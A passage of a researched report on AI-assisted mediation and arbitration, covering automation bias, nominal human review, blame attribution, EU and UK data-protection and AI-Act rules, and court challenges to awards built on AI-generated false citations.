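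Sophie also imagined a future in which AI would lead the sessions and she would review transcripts, "summoned only if there's an issue". A case described by Ivy, another mediator, shows a weakness in that plan. Ivy thought a 30-minute session with a couple had gone quite well, but afterwards the husband wrote that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not mediate together. Ivy said she would not have noticed if he hadn't told her, and a supervisor reading a transcript might have missed it too. The problem emerged because the husband was willing to confide in the mediator, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues doubt that people would trust an AI in the same way.

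Mediators can disagree about whether a human contribution is appropriate. Stephen, also a mediator, recalled working to persuade a husband who "wanted the wife on the street" until the couple reached what Stephen considered a fair agreement. Sophie thought pushing an agreement would be overstepping. Changing the result may protect a weaker party, but it may also put the mediator's values in place of the parties' own.

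Garcia Ayala and colleagues described three AI assistants and worked through how each might fail. One would display each side's demands and suggest a point between them. If a lawyer made an extreme demand as a tactic, the display would present it as a serious position. The mediator would have to either accept the distorted picture or remove the demand and appear to take sides. The researchers conclude that AI would not relieve mediators of their hardest work, because they would also have to supervise the assistant, explain it and sometimes resist it.

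Nobody has built or tested these assistants, and 21 interviews cannot show how common the mediators' views are. But the exercise does identify a drawback that AAA's savings figures would not capture: a mediator watching the software has less attention for the parties. The researchers suggest giving AI narrower jobs, such as answering when a mediator asks whether a session contained any evidence of coercion. The mediator would then decide when to consult it.

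### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A human who oversees AI may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an arbitrator might sign a draft that misreads the contract. The human may also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, such as by rewriting a correct award because one party's letters were more moving.

The best evidence on how often people defer too readily to a machine, known as automation bias, comes from studies of judges who receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and found little sign of automation bias. Several studies report that judges often override the recommendations. In one, the recommendations' influence fell over time, whereas growing complacency would have increased it.

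In the first randomised trial with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received a recommendation followed it 70% of the time. They would often have made the same decision without it, so it changed fewer decisions than that figure suggests. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who received no recommendation.

Laboratory studies also find that algorithmic advice has modest effects. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving it. Green and Chen found that people with advice made more accurate predictions than people without it, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone.

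Human judgment can improve on an algorithm's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups used information that the algorithm did not use, but the more successful judges seem to have chosen relevant information.

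In private meetings, parties tell the mediator things that never appear in the documents. If a seller admits that a bad review is ruining the business, the mediator can use that to improve an AI proposal that focuses on a refund. But irrelevant things, such as how confident one party sounds, can also sway the mediator.

Judges' resistance to risk scores may be a poor guide to how arbitrators treat draft awards. A judge can easily disregard a score and has to make the decision either way, but an arbitrator who disagrees with a draft award has to find the fault and rewrite the reasoning instead of just signing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also notes earlier research finding that people's responses to automated advice varied with their workload and thinking style. Automation bias could therefore be more common among busy reviewers of finished drafts than among judges who see a score.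 The review cannot settle whether it is, because it deals almost entirely with US criminal courts and excludes research on AI-written documents.

### What a careful reviewer is worth

A hypothetical calculation shows how much can depend on the reviewer. All the numbers are invented. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 arbitration awards, of which 100 are wrong. A thorough reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong drafts but also spoils 18 good ones. A glancing reviewer corrects 5 and spoils none. The number of wrong awards that remain is:

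wrong drafts − wrong drafts corrected + good drafts spoiled

| | No review | Glancing review | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Good drafts spoiled | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Drafts changed | 0 | 5 | 78 |
| Wrong awards that remain | 100 | 95 | 58 |

The thorough reviewer prevents 42 wrong awards and the glancing reviewer prevents 5, although both have the same title and sign the same form.

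The benefit of thorough review also depends on how good the AI is. In this example, the thorough reviewer corrects 60% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of the 900 good ones. If a better AI system made only 20 mistakes in 1,000 drafts, a reviewer with the same rates would correct 12 of them but spoil about 20 of the 980 good drafts. That would leave about 28 wrong awards, compared with 20 without review. The reviewer adds more errors than they remove once the AI makes fewer than about 32 mistakes per 1,000 drafts. An institution that improves its AI system therefore needs reviewers who spoil fewer good drafts.

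The calculation is harder to apply to mediation, where the parties can still reject a bad proposal. Mistakes are also harder to define, because two people may reasonably settle on terms that no court would order. A reviewer could still make a proposal worse by removing a trade-off that both sides would have liked, without either side knowing.

Parties in arbitration would find it almost as hard to tell what the reviewer had done. In at least 917 of the 1,000 cases, both reviewers would leave the draft unchanged and issue the same award. In the rest, each party would see only one version of the award. This may help explain how observers in the court experiments could rate a brief review as fair, since they read nothing that showed what the review had missed.

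Even the number of changes would not be enough to tell which reviewer is better. A reviewer who corrected 18 wrong drafts and made 60 correct ones wrong would also have changed 78, but would leave 142 wrong awards.

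## Does a nominal human role mislead disputants about who shaped the outcome?

A nominal human role can mislead disputants, because they see a person's name on the outcome but usually cannot see how little that person did. People may assume that a human is involved when nobody tells them otherwise, and they tend to put more responsibility on that human when they don't know who did what. It is less clear whether knowing the truth would make them less willing to accept the outcome. No published study appears to have asked real parties who they think wrote or checked their settlement, so the evidence comes from observers reading scenarios and people taking part in exercises.

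### Three beliefs that may be false

Suppose the buyer and seller in the jersey dispute receive a proposal for a half refund with a mediator's name at the bottom. An AI system wrote the proposal, and the mediator looked at it for a minute before approving it. The seller may wrongly believe that:

- the mediator wrote the proposal
- the mediator examined the case closely
- the mediator could have changed the proposal, and would have done so if it was unfair.

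Correcting one of these beliefs can leave the others in place. If the platform adds the words "drafted by AI and reviewed by a mediator", the seller learns who wrote the proposal but may become more confident that someone examined the case, because "reviewed" suggests care. A mediator might also study the whole file but be unable to change the result because the platform sets refunds by a formula. Or the mediator might have the power to change the result but never use it.

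*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) asks whether a human has meaningful influence over a case and whether a human appears to have it. It calls the appearance without the influence "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for a feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera that has no shutter. The paper treats both questions as yes-or-no, but acknowledges that people may know a human is present and still misunderstand that human's role. Nominal review is likely to cause this mistake. In the jersey dispute, a mediator did approve the proposal, so the platform can mislead the seller about the mediator's role without stating anything false.

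One of their examples is an official at a vehicle registration office who tells a customer that an insurance card must be on paper. The customer argues, because a person who is listening seems able to make an exception, but the official has no authority to make one. The customer's only false belief is that the official could change the result, and so the customer spends effort on an appeal that cannot work. Nobody has misled the customer about who wrote the rule.

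### Do people infer real judgment from a human's presence?

The worry about human-washing rests on four premises:

1. When people see a human in a process, they infer that someone exercised real judgment.
2. In this process, the human exercised little judgment.
3. The inference made people more willing to accept the process or its outcome.
4. They would have been less willing if they had known how little the human did.

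If all four are true, the institution has gained acceptance that well-informed people would not have given. The term "human-washing" also implies that the automated process is flawed. If the AI's proposal was good, the seller has accepted a good deal for a bad reason, which is less serious.

Researchers have to check at each institution whether the human exercised little judgment. A low rate of changes does not prove it, because even a careful reviewer should change few drafts if the drafts are excellent. The other premises are about how people think, so experiments can test them.

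In an experiment from before the era of chatbots, people readily assumed that a mediator was human. For *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation*, Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues (2019) recruited 48 pairs of students at the University of Haifa, each with one Hebrew speaker and one Arabic speaker. The two sat in separate rooms and made an illustrated story about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, choosing from 157 ready-made phrases that each saw in their own language.

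Half the pairs had human mediators, who were doctoral students with years of experience guiding groups of Jews and Arabs. The other half had a program that followed fixed rules. Experts had already marked each phrase as raising tension, lowering it or doing neither, and the program used these marks to track how heated the story was. It first encouraged participants to express their points of view, and later asked them for ideas about resolving the conflict. The same doctoral students had helped write its messages.

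The researchers did not tell participants which kind of mediator they had. Afterwards, 36 of the 48 people with the automated mediator thought it was a person, compared with 42 of the 48 who had a human mediator. The two groups gave their mediators equivalent fairness ratings, but trust was higher in the human mediator, at 5.15 compared with 4.44 on a six-point scale.

Beliefs about who was mediating cannot alone explain this difference in trust. The share of people who thought they had a human mediator differed by only 12.5 percentage points between the groups. To produce a difference of 0.71 points, believing the mediator was human would have to raise trust by about 5.7 points, and the scale covers only 5. Zancanaro and colleagues suggest that the human mediators' messages may have seemed more natural. If so, people trusted what the human mediators contributed, and a human who only approves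 a machine's messages would not add the same trust.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. People who use chatbots every day may be quicker to suspect that a mediator is automated. An assistant who spoke the participant's language was in the room, which may have made participants more likely to think the mediator was human. The participants were also telling a story together and had no claim to settle.

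The experiment also shows only that people assumed a human was present, not how much judgment they thought the human had exercised. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, come closer to measuring this. Their 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, each read about a legal decision that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, AI only searched for and organised documents. In another, AI did most of the analysis, and a human mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the recommendation.

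Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how far the decision seemed to be the human reviewer's own. The average was 5.66 when AI only handled documents and 3.88 when the human did little more than check procedure. People adjust their view when they learn what the reviewer did. But 3.88 is close to the midpoint, so even a clear description of a minimal check did not convince them that the decision wasn't the reviewer's own. A party who sees only a name and the word "approved" has much less reason to doubt that the reviewer made the decision.

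### Did the inference make people more accepting?

In the 2026 court experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding a human reviewer raised fairness ratings. Fairness ratings don't measure acceptance, though, and readers may have cared more that a judge took responsibility than that the judge seemed to have exercised judgment.

A nominal human reviewer may do little to increase acceptance of a mediated settlement, since Park found no clear loss of acceptance from using AI. The human role could matter more when people decide whether to enter mediation. If a platform advertises "human-reviewed mediation" but the reviewer checks almost nothing, people who would accept AI only with human oversight may be misled into joining, even if the review has no effect on whether they later settle.

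### Would people accept less if they knew?

Chen and colleagues told some readers that the judge's review was brief, and they still rated the process about as fair as one run by a human alone. This supports the worry that nominal review can make an automated process seem legitimate. An institution might not need to hide how short the review was. But the result also counts against the claim that this legitimacy depends on readers' ignorance, since these readers knew the review was brief and that an algorithm had made a recommendation.

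One reply is that the readers knew the review was brief but had to guess how many mistakes a brief review would miss. In the earlier invented example of AI-drafted awards, a glancing review corrected only 5 of the 100 wrong drafts. Someone who assumed that an expert's quick look catches most errors would be badly mistaken about that review, even though the institution had described it honestly.

People do seem to react when a description makes clear that the judge did not exercise judgment. In the experiment by Fine and colleagues, the judge who relied fully on an AI tool received the lowest procedural justice score. Fine and colleagues also found that people saw judges as more legitimate when they relied on their own expertise than when they used AI. "Relied fully on the tool" leaves little doubt about the judge's contribution, whereas "brief review" lets readers assume that the judge thought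 about the case and agreed. However, the score for full reliance was only slightly lower than for expertise alone, so people kept some confidence in the judge even when they knew the tool had made the decision.

Barysė and Sarel's results suggest that people would probably rate a brief review lower if they saw it beside a thorough one. But participants in a side-by-side comparison can see that the researcher has varied the length of the review, and may feel that they ought to prefer the longer one. A lower rating also would not prove that people had misunderstood the brief review when they saw it alone, because they might consider it fair enough but less fair than the thorough one.

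A better test would be to have people rate a brief review, tell them how many wrong decisions such a review catches, and then have them rate it again. A control group would rate it twice without being told. If ratings fell only in the group that was told, people had not understood how few wrong decisions a brief review catches. If ratings stayed the same, people probably value the reviewer for something other than catching mistakes.

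Whether disputants believe a human wrote the proposal may matter less than institutions fear, and that belief may even work against the institutions. Park's participants rated AI-written settlement plans as fairer than human-written ones, so a platform that presents an AI-written plan under a mediator's name could be giving up an advantage. This will not hold everywhere. In the legal advice experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, people relied more on the lawyer when they knew who had written the advice.

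### Who gets the blame when the result is bad?

False beliefs about the human's role can also harm the human. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people may blame a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

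Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that they acted on misleading information, and that the focus on them drew attention away from the control room's designers and from managers who had ignored recurring faults.

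An arbitrator could end up in a similar position. Suppose the arbitrator reads an AI-written case summary that leaves out a contract amendment, then signs an award based on the original terms. The losing party sees the arbitrator's name on the award but would find it much harder to identify the people who built the summary tool, or who gave the arbitrator 30 cases to finish that day.

Experiments on blame suggest that people put more responsibility on a human who works with AI than on one who works with another person, at least when they don't know who caused the problem. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. The team was either two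 people or a person and an AI system, and the story didn't show which member was at fault.

Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. The person's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI system. In one study, for example, observers gave the person about 65 points when the partner was an AI and between 51 and 54 when the partner was human. The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually prefer to avoid blame. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the human as more autonomous than the AI, and in their analysis this perception accounts for a little under half of the effect.

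These studies do not quite show a moral crumple zone. The stories did not specify how much control the person had, so we cannot tell whether the person was blamed more than they deserved. In addition, the bank employee was working on the loans rather than signing off on the AI's work.

Liu and Li's experiment is more direct, because participants read a story that described what the human reviewer could do. The third version of the story fell between the two described above. AI made a recommendation, and the human could inspect the evidence and revise or reject it. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

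| What the AI and the human did | Human's control | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI organised documents, and the human assessed the evidence | 5.07 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| AI made a recommendation, and the human could revise or reject it | 3.94 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| AI did most of the analysis, and the human mainly checked procedure | 3.32 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

When participants knew that the human had done little, they held the human less responsible and the AI more so. The human's responsibility rating fell most, by 1.12 points, when the AI started making recommendations, even though the human could still reject them. Reducing the human's role to a procedural check lowered the rating by only another 0.57 points. The versions differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI's abilities or the human's authority mattered more. Liu and Li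 also did not measure how fair participants thought the process was.

The two sets of results are compatible. In both, people seem to hold the human responsible according to how much freedom or control they think the human had. They assume the human had a lot when the roles are unclear, and less when they learn that the human only checked procedure. Telling parties what the reviewer did could therefore protect the reviewer from unfair blame and the parties from false confidence.

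People may still blame the software when a human reviews its decisions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments, each with 200 people, about AI and human advisers and decision-makers in bail cases. Participants blamed the AI about as much as a human in the same role, but they gave humans more of the responsibility for carrying out the task and making sure defendants' rights were protected.

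Disputants may also blame the company that built the system. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people's judgments depended most on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. When judging the developer, they also considered its control over the system. A disputant who finds it pointless to blame software can still blame the provider or the reviewer, and only the reviewer is named on the document.

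People may assign credit for a good result differently from blame for a bad one. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about people who used a language model to produce something beneficial or harmful. Participants generally gave users more credit for beneficial output when the model had been trained on the user's own earlier work. Such training made little difference to blame for harmful output, with a partial exception in China. In the United Kingdom, participants blamed people who used any language model more than people who used none.

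A mediator who approves a standard AI system's proposals might therefore get little credit when the proposals work and still take much of the blame when they fail. But participants in that experiment used AI to create content, and nobody seems to have measured whom disputants credit for a good settlement that a mediator only approved.

### The case for a signature, and the clerk analogy

A human who is answerable for an award can benefit the parties even without changing the draft. If the award is wrong, the losing party can complain to a named person, who may have to explain it. Software can also produce reasons for a decision, but only the person risks embarrassment or professional discipline, which gives them a reason to refuse a bad draft. That risk may also lead them to ask the provider how well the system works before agreeing to sign anything.

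Lima and colleagues found that people assigned the duty to protect defendants' rights more to humans than to AI, which supports part of this defence. But participants also wanted AI systems to justify their decisions, so a human signature without reasons would not satisfy them.

A human presence can have value even when the human decides nothing. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that many people want a person to deliver a grave medical prognosis, whatever method produced it. A parent might likewise want to hear from a person that the other side has rejected a proposal about the children. A familiar human role can also help people get used to a new system.

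Defenders can also point to law clerks, who research cases for judges and often draft their opinions. A judge who signs a clerk's draft adopts it as the court's decision, and people accept this although the judge did not write every sentence. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a clerk or an AI system wrote the first draft, as long as the person with authority takes responsibility for the final one.

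The analogy with judges' clerks is a good answer to the complaint that the human did not write the text, but a weaker answer to the complaint that the human did not examine the case, because clerks and AI systems fit into a judge's work differently. A judge can tell a clerk which way to decide before the drafting begins, and can ask afterwards why the draft left out a precedent. Clerks also write slowly enough for a judge to read their drafts, while an AI system can draft awards much faster than an arbitrator can check them. If a judge signed clerks' drafts unread, litigants would have much the same complaint as they do about unread AI drafts. Some people may accept the clerk system only because they don't know how it works.

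A signature is meaningful only if the signer had the time, information and authority to refuse. An arbitrator with ten minutes to review a 200-page file can notice a wrong total but probably not a missing letter. More time will not help a mediator who sees only the AI's proposal and not the messages it was based on. A platform may also allow its mediators to reject drafts but count each rejection against their productivity, so they would seldom refuse even a bad proposal.

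The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator seems to give its human arbitrators enough authority and information, since they can revise the award and see the case develop. But the association's published figures don't show whether they have enough time.

Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers the skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to AI-supported decisions, and concludes that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for judges alone. The problem could be worse for a mediator working for a platform, because judges have more authority and independence than most people who might sign an AI draft. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls someone with no real influence on an automated decision "a human fig-leaf".

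Having a person answer for the outcome is worth much less if that person could not have refused to sign it. The losing party can blame the signer, but that does nothing to fix the software or the workload that caused the mistake. The signer is then a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

### Consent in mediation and a mandate in arbitration

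A mediated settlement binds the parties because they agreed to it, so a false belief about who shaped it matters most when it affects their decision to agree. A seller who would have accepted a half refund from anyone loses little by thinking that the mediator wrote the proposal. But a seller who has no idea what a court would order may take the mediator's approval as a sign that half the price is about right, and so rely on an expert opinion that the mediator never formed. The right to reject the proposal then offers little protection, because the false belief is the seller's reason for accepting it.

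False beliefs can also do harm earlier in a mediation, when the parties decide what to reveal. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that people may disclose more to a system that seems human. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which people think they are dealing with a machine while humans work behind it. Users of Expensify, an app for expense reports, were dismayed to learn that human workers had been reading receipts they thought only software would see. Similarly, a husband might tell an AI mediator about his debts because he believes nobody is listening, then find out that a supervisor reads the transcripts. Greater human involvement would make this problem worse if the parties did not know about it.

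In arbitration, the parties agree beforehand to let the arbitrator decide their dispute. If the arbitrator simply signs whatever the software produces, the arbitrator has not made the decision. This is a problem even if the award is correct and neither party ever thought about who wrote it. The losing party can complain that the arbitrator did not do the job, without having to show that a false belief changed anyone's behaviour.

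Parties can agree to give AI a larger role. Both sides must opt in to the AI Arbitrator, so they should expect software to draft the award. But they also agreed that a human arbitrator would review the draft, and they don't get the process they chose if the arbitrator barely looks at it.

Mediation also leaves more time than arbitration to correct a false belief about who shaped the outcome. A mediator can explain who wrote and checked a proposal at any point before the parties sign, while they can still change their minds. In arbitration, a party usually cannot withdraw alone once the process has begun, so the parties need an accurate account of the arbitrator's role before they agree to arbitrate.

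## What do law and institutions require of the human, and what could parties be shown?

Several legal systems treat token human involvement in a decision as no human involvement. Courts and regulators usually ask whether the person involved had the authority, competence and information to change the result, and whether they exercised any judgment. These tests mostly cover binding decisions, so they protect parties to arbitration better than parties to mediation. They are also hard to enforce, because a losing party seldom has evidence of what the human did. Institutions could provide that evidence in several ways, but nobody appears to have tested any of them on people with a real dispute.

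### When a human signature does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

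Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely click "approve" on the machine's output. If the employee has no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

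The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that the review was more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. In arbitration, by contrast, the party challenging the award usually has to provide the evidence.

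Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

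By the same reasoning, an AI draft might count as the decision if arbitrators nearly always adopt it. This would extend the ruling, since SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while an arbitrator and a drafting tool may belong to the same process. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not cover a construction company. A mediator's proposal that the seller can refuse is probably not a decision in the legal sense.

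The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful human involvement.

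None of these tests sets a minimum review time, but they seem stricter than public opinion. Most observers in the 2026 court experiments by Chen and colleagues accepted a brief review, but a data protection authority could decide that the same review was a token gesture.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act also regulates the design and use of the system. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. The list also covers AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". A recital, which guides how the Act is interpreted, limits the alternative dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

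A tool that analyses claims and drafts awards fits this description well. Mediation is harder to classify because the parties create the legal effects of a signed settlement by agreeing to it, and software that suggests trading a refund for a review is not applying the law. An AI mediator that predicts what a court would order is closer to the description. The Act also exempts some tools that do only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, which might cover software that builds chronologies.

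The makers of a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also tell individuals when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A person harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. This is the closest these laws come to a right to know what the human and the AI each did, but it does not cover proposals.

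The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list.

### The award that a Quebec court set aside

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the decision as the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

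Osman, a company that runs a care facility, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The authority refused in 2021. Their agreement allowed 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, and the association representing Osman sent one almost three years later. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as out of time.

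In his own analysis, Jeanniot cited an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award to show that such deadlines are valid. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist.

The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court needs only to find that a fact is more likely than not. The false references were the only legal sources supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning. Sheehan therefore concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and abandoned his duty to check the result.

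The Quebec Superior Court gave several reasons why an arbitrator must not delegate the writing of an award. The parties are entitled to a decision from the person they chose. A decision-maker who tries to write down reasons often discovers that a first impression was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects their opinion alone, and the public must be able to trust the process. Researchers, clerks and translators may still help, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the writing.

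AI use or a false citation does not automatically invalidate an award. The court looks for a significant breach of the agreed procedure, then considers whether the breach damaged the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award. The court might uphold an award if the arbitrator made little use of AI or used it on a minor issue.

Sheehan's finding that the breach probably affected the result is open to question. He reasoned that checking the authorities might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. But in rejecting Osman's other argument, Sheehan cited a genuine Court of Appeal decision that upheld a 120-day contractual notice deadline, so an arbitrator who did the research properly might still have dismissed the claim. That outcome was not certain, because an arbitrator mentioned in the judgment had decided the same question differently.

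Jeanniot has disputed that AI made the decision. Mayer Brown reports that he told *Global Arbitration Review* he had written the award from his own assessment of the case, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The false citations show that nobody checked them, but they are weaker evidence of who decided the case. Even on his account, he added the authorities after reaching his conclusion, so he missed a chance for the law to change his mind.

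### LaPaglia v. Valve

A similar complaint in the United States ended without a ruling on AI. John LaPaglia, a customer of the Steam games platform, accused its owner, Valve, of breaking competition law and sought about $3,267 for the higher prices he said he had paid. An AAA arbitrator rejected his claims in January 2025. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court to cancel the award, partly because he believed the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI.

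Two accounts of the case, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) and SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, describe the evidence he offered:

- The award contained facts that nobody had presented in the arbitration, including a claim that the gaming platform Roblox was succeeding with horror content.
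- The arbitrator issued it 15 days after the final written arguments, over the winter holidays.
- He had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip.
- A law clerk asked ChatGPT about one paragraph, and it answered that AI had probably written it.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence in Quebec. People also write quickly before a holiday and get facts about games wrong, and a chatbot's guess about who wrote a paragraph is unreliable. Valve replied that the chatbot's guess was LaPaglia's only supposed evidence, and that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented him in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had made up.

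In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December without considering whether the arbitrator had used AI. The court lacked jurisdiction because a case of this kind must involve more than $75,000. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. No later ruling on the AI claim appears to exist.

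The $75,000 threshold is a particular problem for small disputes, where automation saves the most. A consumer with the same complaint would usually have to go to state court, and the legal fees could easily exceed the amount in dispute.

### What evidence could a losing party find?

False citations do not always lead a court to conclude that AI made the decision. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes a South African case about whether two children should leave their private school. An acting judge's judgment contained 11 errors, including a reference to a case that did not exist. On appeal, Justice Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for that reference, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She referred the matter to the professional regulator for investigation.

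As AI tools improve, they will probably produce fewer false citations. An arbitrator could also remove them with a database search and then sign an AI-written award without considering the parties' arguments. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the problem of how to detect over-reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors. The Quebec approach, which can catch a careless arbitrator, may miss one who checks the citations but delegates everything else.

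Records of the work would be better evidence. While working as an arbitrator's assistant, Milo wrote the first draft of an award at the arbitrator's direction, and the arbitrator restructured and edited it. The losing party learned about the draft from the arbitrator's detailed bill and challenged the award. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award, holding that the parties had agreed to the assistant's role and that the question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment.

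That case also shows why arbitrators may not want to disclose much. The detailed bill prompted the challenge, and a vaguer one might have avoided it. But the parties' agreement to the help protected the award, so telling them about AI in advance may be safer than letting them find out later.

The Quebec ruling could influence courts elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the rule the court applied closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, under which countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, and the UNCITRAL Model Law, a UN template for national arbitration laws. Most courts applying the Convention require a substantial defect, or a link between the defect and the result, before refusing to enforce an award.

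National rules still differ. Mayer Brown explains that a party challenging an award in England must show both a serious irregularity and that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without it. In France, only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, so a court could annul an award that AI had in effect decided.

### Institutions agree on delegation but not on disclosure

Several arbitration bodies have published guidance on AI that generally requires arbitrators to make the decision themselves. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, which Sheehan quoted, similarly forbids judges to delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program.

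The guidance varies more on what to tell the parties:

- The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) leaves disclosure of AI use to be decided case by case. Arbitrators should, however, tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record.
- The AAA and its international division tell arbitrators to disclose generative AI use that materially affects the process or the reasoning behind a decision.
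- The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm encourages tribunals to disclose any use of AI to research or interpret the facts and the law, or to apply the law to the facts.

Under the AAA standard, the arbitrator has to judge whether the AI affected the reasoning. An arbitrator with automation bias may honestly believe that it did not. The SCC standard is easier to apply because it is based on the task. But none of the three standards requires arbitrators to report how long they spent checking the AI's work or what they changed.

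JAMS, a competitor of the AAA, has not gone this far. Bloomberg Government reports that it offers AI transcription but has issued guidelines only for disputes that involve AI systems.

Parties can also agree to a larger role for AI. Milo argues that this is acceptable in arbitration if they know what they are agreeing to, and gives the AAA's AI Arbitrator as an example. The French rule that only a natural person can be an arbitrator suggests that such an agreement may not be enough everywhere.

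### Mediation has no award to challenge

In mediation, a party who feels misled about the human's role has fewer ways to object afterwards. A settlement usually lists terms without reasons or legal citations, so it is unlikely to contain the kind of evidence that decided the Quebec case. Mediation is also usually confidential, which can make it difficult to question the mediator in court.

The party could try to cancel the settlement under contract law by arguing that it rested on a false statement or a mistake. But these rules often depend on what the other party said or knew. If the platform gave the seller a false impression of the mediator's work, the buyer may have done nothing wrong and may have a good claim to keep the deal.

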